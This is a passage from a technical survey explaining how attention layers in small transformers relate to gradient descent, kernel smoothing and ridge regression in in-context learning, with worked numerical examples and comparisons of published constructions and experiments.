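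A scale of 0.13 makes both averages nearly flat, which allows a first-order approximation. Write $s_i = x_i \cdot x_\star$ for the dot products, $\bar{s}$ for their mean and $\bar{y}$ for the mean answer, and let the scales be $\pm\gamma$. For small $\gamma$, $\exp(\gamma s_i) \approx 1 + \gamma s_i$, so the positive head's average is

$$\frac{\sum_i (1 + \gamma s_i)\, y_i}{n(1 + \gamma \bar{s})} \approx \bar{y} + \frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_i y_i\,(s_i - \bar{s})$$

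The negative head's average is the same with the sign of $\gamma$ reversed. Subtracting one from the other cancels $\bar{y}$ and doubles the remaining term. After multiplying by $\mu$, the prediction is

$$\hat{y} \approx \frac{2\mu\gamma}{n}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}) \cdot x_\star$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean input. This is one gradient step from zero, with a learning rate of $2\mu\gamma$, on inputs whose mean has been subtracted. The rounded values give a rate of $2 \times 3.5 \times 0.13 = 0.91$, and the unrounded ones (3.5006 and 0.1267) give 0.887. The best rate in He and colleagues' theory is $1/(1 + (1 + \sigma^2)\,d/n)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $d$ is now the number of coordinates. For this experiment it comes to 0.879.

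One head can't do the same because nothing cancels the mean answer $\bar{y}$. When the inputs are centred on zero, $\bar{y}$ is useless for predicting from a linear rule, and multiplying the head's average by 3.5 would multiply $\bar{y}$ too. A single head therefore uses a smaller output scale and a narrower window.

A prompt with two examples, $-1 \to -2$ and $1 \to 2$, illustrates the effect of the trained values. Its hidden coefficient is 2 and its mean input is zero, so subtracting the mean changes nothing.

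| Test input | Hidden rule | One gradient step, $\eta = 0.887$ | Two softmax heads | One softmax head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.77 | 1.76 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 6 | 5.32 | 5.08 | 2.60 |
| 30 | 60 | 53.2 | 13.99 | 2.84 |

At 1 and 3, the two-head layer's output is close to the gradient step's, and at 3 it is well outside the range of the answers in the prompt. At 30, it is close to its upper limit of 14. The limit exists because each average must stay between $-2$ and 2, so their difference is at most 4, which is then multiplied by 3.5. The layer is exactly described by two kernel smoothers for every test input, but the gradient-step description holds only where $\gamma$ times the dot products is small. In the training prompts, the dot products have a standard deviation of about 2.2, so most are small enough for the approximation to be good.

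Subtracting the mean can also do harm. In the running example both inputs have 1 as their first coordinate, so subtracting the mean erases that coordinate. The two-head layer then predicts 0.22 at $(2,1)$, where the rule gives 5. The inputs used by He and colleagues were centred on zero and their prompts had 40 examples, so the mean was small and the correction made little difference.

He et al. proved that their approximation to the layer's error is lowest as $\gamma$ shrinks to zero and $\mu$ grows to compensate, and that in this limit the layer coincides with the mean-centred gradient step. Training stopped short of the limit, which they attribute to a long, flat valley in the error, along which the final value of $\gamma$ depends on the optimiser's settings.

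### How well the two-head layer predicts

In tests, the single head had larger errors than the layers with several heads. Those layers all had the same error curve, which also matched the curves for one gradient step with or without subtracting the mean. For 40 examples, He and colleagues' approximate formula gives an expected squared error of 0.37 for the best single head and 0.22 for the best pair. Each figure includes 0.10 from noise that no method can predict.

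The Bayes estimator, which here is ridge regression with the right penalty, did better than all of these. He and colleagues describe the trained layer as nearly optimal up to a constant factor. For large prompts, their theorem bounds the ratio of the layer's error to the Bayes estimator's. With this experiment's noise and 8 examples per coordinate, the bound is about 2.1, and with a tenth of the noise it rises to about 12. Ridge regression can recover the rule almost perfectly when there is little noise, but a single gradient step still has errors from overlapping inputs.

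Softmax attention had a clear advantage over linear attention on prompts of a different length from those in training. He and colleagues trained both on prompts with 40 examples and tested them on prompts with 10 to 100. The softmax layers kept improving as the number of examples grew, while the error of linear attention rose beyond 40. Linear attention adds a term for every example, and its trained weights divide the total by 40, so with 80 examples it takes a step twice as long as it should. Softmax attention avoids this problem because it divides by a sum that grows with the prompt.

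The exponential itself mattered little. He et al. replaced it with $1 + Cx$, $(1 + Cx)^2$ and $1 + \tanh(x)$, but kept the division by the sum. Two-head layers again learned one positive and one negative head, with effective learning rates between 0.88 and 1.01. On this task the layer uses only the function's slope near zero and the normalisation.

Gabet, Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures*, explain when the softmax matters more by studying prompts of unlimited length, where the sums in the formula become averages over a probability distribution. If that distribution is Gaussian, a softmax head's output is exactly a linear function of the query vector plus a constant, whatever the bandwidth. For He and colleagues' kind of task, even one head therefore recovers the hidden rule if $\mu = 1/\omega$. The output is still an average of the prompt's answers, but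 it can be arbitrarily large because an unlimited prompt contains arbitrarily large answers. The second head therefore has an advantage only when prompts are finite.

Gabet and colleagues show that when the data come in several Gaussian clusters, the softmax head also weights the clusters by how well they match the query vector, whereas linear attention combines them in fixed proportions. They tested the difference on denoising, which means recovering a point from a noisy copy. The best method estimates which cluster the point came from, then moves the copy towards that cluster. Two softmax heads can reproduce this method exactly, but linear attention can't come close to its error with any number of heads. This weighting is unnecessary for separating two Gaussian classes with the same spread, because the best boundary is a straight line.

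### Gradient descent on a function

He and colleagues' result needs two heads and a very wide window. There is another way to relate softmax attention to gradient descent, which works for a single head at any bandwidth, but it changes what the gradient step updates. Cheng, Chen and Sra (2023), in *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context*, use functional gradient descent, also called kernel gradient descent. Instead of a list of coefficients, it updates a whole function $f$:

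$$f_{\text{new}}(x) = f(x) + r\sum_i \big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)\, k(x, x_i)$$

Here $r$ is the step size, and each example adds a copy of the kernel centred on its input, with a height proportional to the current error there. With a Gaussian kernel, the update is a sum of bumps that move the function towards the answers. With the dot product as the kernel, every term is linear in $x$, and the procedure is ordinary gradient descent on $w$. Cheng and colleagues proved that attention can carry out these steps with scores computed from any kernel.

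Softmax attention isn't quite a kernel, because its weight on one example depends on all the others, and a kernel is a function of only two inputs. Cheng and colleagues show that the softmax version differs from the exponential-kernel version only by the factor $1/\sum_j k(x, x_j)$. Starting from $f = 0$, one step with this factor and $r = 1$ gives the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. Kernel smoothing is therefore one functional gradient step from zero in which each test input has its own step size. In the running example with $\omega = 1$, the step size is $1/(e^2 + e^3) \approx 0.036$ at $(2,1)$ and 0.5 at the origin.

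Their experiments suggest that the factor has drawbacks as well as benefits. They trained transformers with different kinds of attention on functions drawn at random using an exponential kernel. With 14 examples and few layers, softmax attention was more accurate than attention using the plain exponential. With 6 examples and at least five layers, the plain exponential was better. They conjecture that the softmax achieves more per step but uses the examples less efficiently.

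*Softmax ≥ Linear* applies the idea to classification. In its main experiment, each prompt has 100 examples in five classes. Each input is a five-dimensional unit vector, and its class is that of the nearest of five hidden prototypes. Because the inputs all have the same length, the softmax gives a Gaussian kernel. The layer adds up the attention on each class's examples, multiplies each sum by a constant and turns the results into probabilities. The paper shows that this equals one step of kernel gradient descent from zero, with a learning rate that adapts to the context, shrinking when many examples lie close to the test input.

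The range limit is harmless in classification, because the predicted class is the one with the largest share. The output scale only affects confidence. For example, if two classes have shares of 0.6 and 0.4 and the scale is 10, the first class gets a probability of 0.88.

To test whether training finds this solution, the paper compared a trained softmax layer with the gradient-step formula, choosing the formula's kernel width and output scale by search. On 512 prompts, the two had almost exactly the same loss and gave the correct class almost exactly the same probability. This agreement shows that the trained matrices took the simple form under which both the gradient-descent and kernel-smoothing descriptions hold. It is not evidence for gradient descent over kernel smoothing, since the formula is also a weighted vote by similarity.

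The paper also separated the effects of the kernel width and the adaptive rate. Kernel gradient descent with a well-chosen width and a fixed rate was about as accurate as the full softmax layer, but had a higher loss because it was less confident when right. A softmax layer with the width fixed at a poor value gained little from its adaptive rate. So the width accounts for most of the accuracy, and the adaptive rate mainly improves the confidence of the predictions. The importance of the width fits Collins and colleagues' account of what is learned in training. Linear attention can adjust neither the width nor the rate, and even when the test input was identical to an example in the prompt, many fairly close examples from another class could outweigh it.

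*Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) extends the classification result with softmax transformers in which each layer performs exactly one step of normalised gradient descent, a variant that rescales the gradient. Zhang and Cao show that training a single layer to imitate a gradient step can produce the required weights. This doesn't establish that a layer trained only to predict labels would reach the same solution.

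Some training runs in *Softmax ≥ Linear* produced a layer that attends to the examples furthest from the test input and rules out their classes, rather than voting for the classes of similar examples. The paper calls this strategy elimination. He and colleagues' negative head does the same with numerical answers, but it works alongside a positive head, whereas the single head in these classifiers used only the dissimilar examples.

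## Does the retrieval description survive when layers are stacked?

A stack of attention layers that runs gradient descent outputs a weighted sum of the examples' answers, no matter how many steps it runs. But from the second step on, the weight on each example depends on all the inputs in the prompt, and an example can get a large weight without resembling the test input. So the retrieval description holds only in a weak sense. This partly contradicts von Oswald and colleagues, who argued that the kernel-smoothing view appears only because people look at a single layer.

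### Rewriting the answers layer by layer

In their construction, each layer outputs the values that the next layer uses. In the running example, the prompt contains $(1,0) \to 2$ and $(1,1) \to 3$, the test input is $(2,1)$, the hidden rule is $(2,1)$, and $\eta = 1$. As before, one layer leaves the unexplained parts of the answers, $-0.5$ and $-1$, in the examples' slots and the negative of the prediction, $-6.5$, at the test position.

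A second layer with the same matrices uses these leftovers as the new answers. The test input's dot products with the examples are still 2 and 3, so the layer adds $\tfrac{1}{2}(2 \times 0.5 + 3 \times 1) = 2$ to the test position. The test position then holds $-4.5$, which corresponds to a prediction of 4.5. Two ordinary gradient steps give the same prediction, because the second step moves the coefficients from $(2.5, 1.5)$ to $(1.75, 1)$.

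| Layers | Leftover answer at (1,0) | Leftover answer at (1,1) | Prediction at (2,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.125 | 5.125 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0 | 4.94 |

The predictions oscillate around the correct value of 5 and converge to it. A learning rate above about 1.53 would make the oscillations grow on this prompt instead.

From the second layer on, the test position has to stay out of the keys and values, because its answer slot no longer holds zero. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, build this exclusion into the layer and prove a more general result. A stack of $L$ linear attention layers can compute $L$ steps of the form

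$$w_{\ell+1} = w_\ell - A_\ell\, \nabla L(w_\ell)$$

starting from zero, where $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the squared error and $A_\ell$ is a matrix stored in the layer's weights. Multiplying the gradient by a matrix in this way is called preconditioning. If $A_\ell$ is a multiple of the identity, the step is ordinary gradient descent with its own learning rate. Because $A_\ell$ is the same for every prompt, it can undo correlations that the inputs have on average, but not those peculiar to one prompt.

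Further steps do correct for the prompt's own correlations, by building up the inverse covariance that a single step leaves out. With $C = X^\top X$, the rule after $k$ steps is

$$w_k = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\Big(I - \frac{\eta}{N}C\Big)^j X^\top y$$

This is the matrix version of the geometric series $1 + r + r^2 + \dots = 1/(1-r)$. If the learning rate is small enough and $C$ has an inverse, the sum approaches $C^{-1}X^\top y$, the least-squares solution.

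The formula also shows how depth limits the solution. After $k$ steps, $w_k$ can only be a combination of $X^\top y$, $C X^\top y$ and so on up to $C^{k-1}X^\top y$. The set of all such combinations is called a Krylov subspace. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) finds the same kind of limit in classification and concludes that a linear transformer needs enough layers to reach the best classifier for every task.

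### GD++ changes the inputs too

In the construction so far, the inputs stay the same from layer to layer. Von Oswald and colleagues also describe a variant called GD++, which they introduced because trained stacks did better than plain gradient descent. Each layer takes a gradient step and also replaces every input, including the test input, with

$$x_j \leftarrow x_j - \gamma \sum_i x_i\,(x_i \cdot x_j) = (I - \gamma X^\top X)\, x_j$$

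They write the matrix as $I - \gamma XX^\top$ because they store inputs as columns. One attention head can update both the input and the answer. Its value matrix passes on the input along with the error, and its projection matrix multiplies the input part by $-\gamma$ and the answer part by $\eta/N$.

The subtraction shrinks the directions that the inputs share. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the example inputs $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ become $(0.6, -0.2)$ and $(0.4, 0.6)$, and the angle between them widens from 45 to about 75 degrees. A single gradient step is exact for inputs of equal length at right angles, so the problem is now easier for the next step.

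More generally, GD++ improves the conditioning. Gradient descent is slow when the error rises steeply in some directions and gently in others, because a learning rate small enough for the steepest direction is too small for the rest. The condition number, which is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of $C$ to the smallest, measures this difference in steepness. GD++ turns each eigenvalue $\lambda$ into $\lambda(1 - \gamma\lambda)^2$. In the running example, the eigenvalues change from 2.62 and 0.38 to 0.59 and 0.33, so the condition number falls from 6.9 to 1.8. With the best single learning rate, a gradient step can leave up to 75% of the error in the coefficients without this change, and up to 29% with it.

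Von Oswald and colleagues report eigenvalues between 0.097 and 7.7 for prompts with 25 examples, a ratio of about 80. With $\gamma = 0.099$, the value they found in a trained model, their formula reduces the ratio to about 16 at worst. Changing the inputs also lets two layers of GD++ produce terms up to $C^3 X^\top y$, which would take four steps of plain gradient descent.

### Storing the rule itself

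Unlike the previous two constructions, the one by Akyürek and colleagues stores $w$ explicitly, as a list of numbers in the transformer's activations. They first show that a single layer can copy entries from an earlier position, multiply matrices stored at the same position, divide by a stored number, or apply a fixed linear map and add a constant. The multiplication relies on GeLU, a smooth nonlinear function used in many transformers, because $\text{GeLU}(a+b) - \text{GeLU}(a) - \text{GeLU}(b)$ is approximately proportional to $ab$ for small $a$ and $b$.

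The construction in Theorem 1 chains nine of these operations into one gradient step on one example. It copies the example's input to the position of its answer, computes the error of the current rule, multiplies the error by the input, adds the ridge penalty's contribution and updates $w$. It then copies the new $w$ to the test position and takes the dot product with the test input. The construction needs a fixed number of layers and a hidden size of $O(d)$, so the length of the vector at each position grows in proportion to the number of input coordinates, $d$.

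The order of the examples in the prompt matters because each step uses only one example. If each step in the running example adds half the error times the input, with no penalty, reading $(1,0)$ first gives the rule $(2,1)$, which happens to be right, while reading $(1,1)$ first gives $(1.75, 1.5)$.

Theorem 2 does the same for ridge regression, where the difficult part is the inverse of $X^\top X + \lambda I$. The Sherman–Morrison formula updates an inverse when one example is added:

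$$(A + xx^\top)^{-1} = A^{-1} - \frac{A^{-1}xx^\top A^{-1}}{1 + x^\top A^{-1}x}$$

The process starts from $\lambda I$, whose inverse is $I/\lambda$. In the running example with $\lambda = 1$, adding $(1,0)$ and then $(1,1)$ changes the inverse as follows:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \to \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \to \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & -0.2 \\ -0.2 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

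Multiplying the last matrix by $X^\top y = (5,3)$ gives the ridge solution $(1.4, 0.8)$, which predicts 3.6 for the test input. The transformer has to store a $d \times d$ matrix, so its hidden size is $O(d^2)$.

| Construction | What the activations hold | Size of each position's vector | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Oswald and colleagues, gradient descent | Leftover answers | $d + 1$ | One per step over all examples |
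| von Oswald and colleagues, GD++ | Leftover answers, changed inputs | $d + 1$ | One per step over all examples |
| Akyürek and colleagues, Theorem 1 | The rule $w$ | $O(d)$ | A fixed number per example |
| Akyürek and colleagues, Theorem 2 | An inverse matrix and $w$ | $O(d^2)$ | A fixed number per example |

### Still a weighted sum after any number of steps

All four constructions look more like fitting a rule than like looking up answers. But each can also be written as a weighted sum of the answers in the prompt. To see this for gradient descent, let $K$ be the table of dot products between the examples, and let $k(x_\star)$ list their dot products with the test input. Each step multiplies the leftover answers by $I - \frac{\eta}{N}K$, and adds to the prediction the leftover answers weighted by $\frac{\eta}{N}k(x_\star)$. After $k$ steps from zero, the prediction is therefore $\hat{y}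 = \sum_i a_i y_i$, with weights

$$a = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\Big(I - \frac{\eta}{N}K\Big)^j k(x_\star)$$

The answers don't appear anywhere in the formula for $a$. Statisticians call a predictor with this property a linear smoother. Ridge regression is one too, with weights

$$a = (K + \lambda I)^{-1}k(x_\star)$$

So is GD++, because it uses only inputs to change the inputs. The one-example-at-a-time method also qualifies, although its weights depend on the order of the examples as well. In the running example, the weights on the answers 2 and 3 are:

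| Method | Weights at (2,1) | Prediction (rule gives 5) | Weights at (0,1) | Prediction (rule gives 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 1, 1.5 | 6.5 | 0, 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Two gradient steps | 0.75, 1 | 4.5 | −0.25, 0.5 | 1 |
| Ridge regression, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.6, 0.8 | 3.6 | −0.2, 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Least squares | 1, 1 | 5 | −1, 1 | 1 |

Von Oswald and colleagues' argument rests on the repeated adjustment of answers, which statisticians had studied long before transformers as a way to improve kernel smoothing. In 1977 John Tukey proposed "twicing", which means smoothing the answers, smoothing the remaining errors and adding the two results. In *L2 boosting in kernel regression* (2009), Park, Lee and Ha analysed any number of repetitions with the Nadaraya–Watson estimator and derived the procedure from functional gradient descent. A stack of softmax layers that rewrites the answers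 with a step size of 1 carries out the same procedure.

If $w_i(x)$ are the weights of one smoothing pass and $\tilde{w}_j(x)$ are the combined weights so far, Park and colleagues give the next weights as

$$\hat{w}_j(x) = w_j(x) + \tilde{w}_j(x) - \sum_i w_i(x)\,\tilde{w}_j(x_i)$$

These weights still depend only on the inputs and sum to one. But they can be negative, so stacking averages doesn't necessarily produce an average. For evenly spaced inputs, twicing is nearly the same as one pass with a new kernel, which is twice the original kernel minus a blurred copy of it. The new kernel is positive near the test input and negative further away.

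Park and colleagues prove that each repetition greatly reduces the systematic error from averaging over a window, without changing how fast the error from noise shrinks as examples are added. But too many repetitions on a fixed set of examples overfit the noise.

The conclusion extends beyond Nadaraya–Watson. *Recursive bias estimation for multivariate regression smoothers* (2011) observes that repeatedly smoothing the errors of any linear smoother produces another linear smoother. *Recursive Bias Estimation and L2 Boosting* (2008) warns that this process diverges with some common smoothers.

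Fully minimising the error still gives a predictor of this class. Cheng and colleagues proved that, as layers are added, their functional gradient construction approaches the best possible prediction, provided that the attention kernel matches the Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions) that produced the data. *Continuum Transformers Perform In-Context Learning by Operator Gradient Descent* (2025) builds on this result. Kernel ridge regression gives this same best prediction, so even in the limit of infinitely many layers, the output is a weighted sum of the answers in the prompt. Shen and colleagues used several layers to build a transformer that does one exact pass of kernel smoothing, so depth need not change the description.

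### What is left of "retrieval"

Von Oswald and colleagues are right about kernel smoothing in the narrow sense, where each example's score is a fixed function of its input and the test input. Suppose the second example in the prompt were $(0,1) \to 1$ instead of $(1,1) \to 3$. The dot product between the first example's input and the test input $(2,1)$ would still be 2, and one gradient step would still give the first answer a weight of 1. Least squares would change that weight from 1 to 2. No fixed function of only the first example and the test input can produce both least-squares weights.

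Sollich and Williams, in *Using the Equivalent Kernel to Understand Gaussian Process Regression*, tested whether the weights approach a pairwise form when there are many examples. Gaussian process regression makes the same predictions as kernel ridge regression with the noise variance as the penalty, and Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, also describe it as linear smoothing. Its weights depend on where all the examples lie, but a fixed function called the equivalent kernel approximates them when the examples are densely spread.

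In a plot with 100 examples per unit of length, the true weights and the equivalent kernel agreed well, and both went negative at some distances. But when Sollich and Williams used the equivalent kernel to predict from a finite set of examples, its error was significantly larger than the full method's, by a roughly constant factor. The extra error was largest when the answers contained little noise. They concluded that good predictions depend on the detailed structure of the weights. This is good evidence that the dependence on other inputs matters in practice, even where a pairwise similarity seems to be a close approximation.

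The test input $(0,1)$ is even harder to reconcile with the everyday meaning of retrieval. Its dot product with $(1,0)$ is zero, so one gradient step ignores that example. Least squares gives $(1,0)$ a weight of $-1$ and $(1,1)$ a weight of $1$, because $(0,1) = (1,1) - (1,0)$. Applying the same weights to the answers gives $3 - 2 = 1$. If $(1,1)$ were missing from the prompt, the least-squares rule with the smallest coefficients would give $(1,0)$ a weight of zero, so $(1,0)$ affects this prediction only in combination with $(1,1)$.

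In the plain gradient descent construction, the test position never attends to $(1,0)$, because their dot product is zero in every layer. The answer at $(1,0)$ still affects the prediction, because it changes the leftover answer at $(1,1)$ in the first layer, and the test position uses that leftover in the second. Anyone who looked only at the test position's attention scores would conclude that $(1,0)$ has no effect on the prediction, although the weight on its answer approaches $-1$ as layers are added. In GD++ with $\gamma = 0.2$, the influence is easier to see, because the change to the inputs makes the dot product $-0.28$ in the second layer.

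All of this can still be called retrieval if the word means only that the model stores answers and adds them up with weights computed from the inputs. But that definition also covers ordinary least squares, the standard example of fitting a rule. It no longer implies that the model relies on examples similar to the test input, which is what made the retrieval description informative.

Even the broad sense has a limit, since a linear smoother's weights can't depend on the answers. Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (*Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, 2024) prove that every layer of a linear transformer maintains the coefficients of an implicit linear regression. When they trained linear transformers on prompts with different amounts of noise, the models learned a method with momentum (carrying over part of the previous step) and a rescaling that adapts to the noise level.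 If the noise affects only the answers, a model has to estimate it from the answers, so the weights depend on them. The same happens in ordinary statistics when someone uses the answers to choose a ridge penalty or, as Park and colleagues recommend, to decide when to stop smoothing. The prediction is still a weighted sum of the answers, but doubling every answer might not double it.

### Solving for coefficients or over examples

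Ridge regression has a primal form, which solves for the $d$ coefficients, and a dual form, which solves for weights over the $N$ examples. They agree because of a short identity. Multiplying out the brackets shows that

$$(X^\top X + \lambda I)\,X^\top = X^\top (XX^\top + \lambda I)$$

since both sides equal $X^\top X X^\top + \lambda X^\top$. Multiplying by the inverse of each bracket gives

$$(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y = X^\top (XX^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}y$$

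The left side is the usual formula for $w$. Taking the dot product of the right side with $x_\star$ gives $k(x_\star)^\top(K + \lambda I)^{-1}y$, because $XX^\top$ is the table $K$.

The two forms make the same predictions but take different amounts of computation. The primal form inverts a $d \times d$ matrix, which takes about $d^3$ operations, and the dual form inverts an $N \times N$ matrix, which takes about $N^3$. With 8 coordinates and 40 examples, as in Akyürek and colleagues' experiments, the primal form takes roughly 500 operations and the dual form 64,000. With 1,000 coordinates and the same 40 examples, the primal form takes a billion. The primal matrix also stays the same size as the prompt gets longer, which is why the hidden size in Theorem 2 depends on $d$ and not on the number of examples.

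Gradient descent offers a similar choice within each layer, because the operations in linear attention can be regrouped to reduce computation. Scoring every pair of positions takes about $N^2 d$ multiplications, while summing over the examples first takes about $Nd$. GD++ needs about $Nd^2$, because it also has to build the $d \times d$ matrix that changes the inputs. Regrouping saves computation only when the kernel is a dot product of reasonably short vectors. A Gaussian kernel is equivalent to a dot product of infinitely long vectors, so an exact solution has to work over the examples.

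## Which algorithm do small trained transformers end up running?

On regression prompts, a single trained layer of linear attention performs one step of gradient descent, which is provably the best it can do in the standard set-up. Deeper models learn a faster algorithm than plain gradient descent, but researchers disagree about what to call it. Researchers study what training produces, rather than what hand-chosen weights can do, by comparing a trained model with a known algorithm or by proving where training must end.

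### Comparing a trained layer with a constructed one

Von Oswald and colleagues trained single layers of linear attention on prompts with 10 examples of a hidden linear rule. Each input had 10 coordinates, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and the answers contained no noise. They compared the trained layers with the layer from Proposition 1, whose learning rate they chose to minimize error over 10,000 tasks.

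One gradient step solves this problem poorly. Even at the best learning rate, about 1.5, the fitted coefficients are half their true size on average, and the squared error falls by only about half. A layer that had learned a much better method would therefore have been easy to spot.

On 10,000 new tasks, the trained and constructed layers made almost the same predictions. Their sensitivities, meaning how much the prediction changes with each coordinate of the test input, also agreed. Because the prediction is linear in the test input, these sensitivities are the coefficients of the rule each layer applies.

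Different calculations can give the same predictions, so von Oswald and colleagues also compared the trained weights with the constructed ones. After they corrected for the free choice of scale, the two sets visibly matched. A layer with the average of the two sets had the same loss as either. This is stronger evidence than matching predictions, because averaging the weights of two networks that work differently would normally produce a network that performs poorly.

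Von Oswald and colleagues also tested inputs outside the training range, where both layers failed in the same way. With the learning rate fixed, doubling the range of the inputs makes the gradient step four times too long. The coefficients then come out at about twice their true size on average, and the squared error is about five times what you'd get by always answering zero. A layer that had learned to solve the regression problem in general would not fail this way. They also scaled up the hidden coefficients, but this is a weaker test, because the error of any linear smoother grows in proportion to the coefficients when the answers have no noise.

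In a further test, they applied the trained layer several times in a row, although it had run only once per prompt in training. With the updates damped by a factor of 0.75, the layer's loss fell exactly as it did for repeated gradient steps.

In all these tests, the prompts put each input and its answer at the same position. When von Oswald and colleagues put them at separate positions, a two-layer model matched one gradient step, not two, and took about ten times as long to train. Shortly before its loss dropped, the first layer's output at each position became sensitive to the next position. This suggests that the first layer learned to copy answers next to their inputs, leaving only the second layer for the gradient step. Training failed unless the first layer had a softmax.

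### What the proofs say about one layer

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, explain the match for a single layer. They assume standard normal inputs and hidden coefficients, and allow noise in the answers. They show that the layer's expected error equals a constant plus the expected squared distance between the coefficients it applies and the ridge regression solution. Training therefore pushes the layer towards ridge regression, but the layer can't compute it exactly, because ridge regression inverts a matrix that differs for every prompt and linear attention can only multiply and add.

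The best available substitute is a multiple of $X^\top y$, which is one gradient step from zero. No direction is special when the inputs spread equally in all directions, so the layer gains nothing by treating some coordinates differently. The best learning rate is

$$\eta = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{w}_{\text{ridge}} \cdot X^\top y]}{\mathbb{E}\,\|X^\top y\|^2}$$

which is the usual least-squares formula for approximating one vector by a multiple of another.

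When the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the optimum is a preconditioned step. Ahn and colleagues derived it for normally distributed inputs with covariance matrix $\Lambda$, and Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, found the same solution. With $N$ examples in each training prompt and $M$ in the test prompt, the layer applies the coefficients

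$$w = \Gamma^{-1}\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad \Gamma = \Big(1 + \frac{1}{N}\Big)\Lambda + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)}{N}\, I$$

where $\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)$ is the sum of the input variances. For long training prompts, $\Gamma$ is close to $\Lambda$, so the layer supplies the inverse covariance that a plain gradient step leaves out. But this is the training prompts' average covariance, not the current prompt's. The last term makes the layer more cautious when training prompts are short.

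Suppose the inputs have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 4 and 1, and each training prompt has 10 examples. Then $\Gamma$ has diagonal entries 4.9 and 1.6. On a very long test prompt, the layer recovers $4/4.9$, or 82%, of the first coefficient and $1/1.6$, or 62%, of the second. More examples in the test prompt wouldn't help, because the shrinkage learned from short training prompts is fixed after training. Zhang and colleagues prove that the excess error from this shrinkage decreases in proportion to $1/N^2$, and the rest in proportion to $1/M$.

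| Result | Inputs | Hidden rule | What the optimal layer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahankali and colleagues | Standard normal | Linear, standard normal coefficients, noisy answers | One gradient step |
| Mahankali and colleagues | Normal, covariance $\Sigma$ | Linear, coefficients with covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$ | One preconditioned step |
| Mahankali and colleagues | Standard normal | Nonlinear, with no preferred direction | One gradient step for a linear rule |
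| Ahn and colleagues | Normal, any covariance | Linear, standard normal coefficients, no noise | One preconditioned step |
| Zhang and colleagues | Normal, any covariance | Linear, standard normal coefficients, no noise | The same step, which training provably reaches |

Even when a nonlinear neural network with random weights generates the answers, the best layer still takes one gradient step towards a linear rule. Mahankali and colleagues attribute this to the architecture, which prevents the layer from using any richer structure in the answers. So the gradient step reflects what one layer of linear attention can compute more than the kind of learning the task requires.

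The loss here is not convex, so training could stop at a solution worse than the optimum. Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) still reaches the optimum when trained on an unlimited supply of prompts. Their proof requires small starting weights of a particular form, which keeps the layer's two matrices balanced as they grow. They leave other starting weights open, but von Oswald and colleagues' experiments suggest that ordinary training usually reaches the same solution.

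The formula also predicts failures. Suppose both coordinates in the example have variance 4 at test time. The layer still divides the second by 1.6, so it returns 2.5 times the true coefficient. Zhang and colleagues prove that a single linear layer is not robust to such shifts, even if the covariance varies between training prompts. In their experiments, larger transformers with nonlinear layers were more robust, especially after training on varied covariances. These models must therefore adapt to the inputs in the prompt, which a single preconditioned step can't do.

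### Larger transformers and textbook methods

Akyürek and colleagues studied transformers with softmax attention and up to 16 layers, whose weights are too complicated to compare with a construction. They compared predictions instead, using two measures of how far apart two methods are. The squared prediction difference is the average of

$$\big(\hat{y}_A(x_\star) - \hat{y}_B(x_\star)\big)^2$$

over prompts and test inputs, where $A$ and $B$ are the methods. The implicit linear weight difference compares coefficients. It gives a method many test inputs for the same prompt, fits a linear rule to the predictions, and measures the squared distance $\|\hat{w}_A - \hat{w}_B\|^2$ between the rules for the two methods. With standard normal inputs, these two measures coincide for exactly linear methods, so they can differ only to the extent that the transformer departs from a linear rule.

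Their main model had 16 layers, and the inputs had 8 coordinates. On prompts without noise, its predictions matched those of ordinary least squares for almost any number of examples, with a squared difference below 0.01 after dividing by the number of coordinates. One gradient step, one pass of gradient descent through the examples, and ridge regression with a fixed penalty all fitted less well. Nearest neighbours, which averages the answers of the three closest examples, fitted worst, with or without weighting by distance. This is good evidence against the everyday version of the retrieval description for this model, but not against the broad version, because least squares also predicts a weighted sum of the examples' answers.

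With fewer than 8 examples, many linear rules fit the prompt perfectly. The model's predictions consistently matched the rule with the smallest coefficients, which is also the one least squares selects by convention. Akyürek and colleagues suggest this is because the hidden coefficients in training came from a normal distribution centred on zero, which makes small coefficients more likely. They tested this by adding noise, which makes the best ridge penalty $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $\tau^2$ that of the hidden coefficients. For every combination of the two variances they tried, this penalty also best fitted the model's predictions. The training distribution therefore determined how strongly the model shrinks its coefficients.

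Depth changed which method fitted best:

| Layers | Best-fitting method on noiseless prompts |
|---|---|
| 1 | One gradient step, though the fit was poor |
| 2 to 4 | Ridge regression |
| 8 or more | Ordinary least squares |

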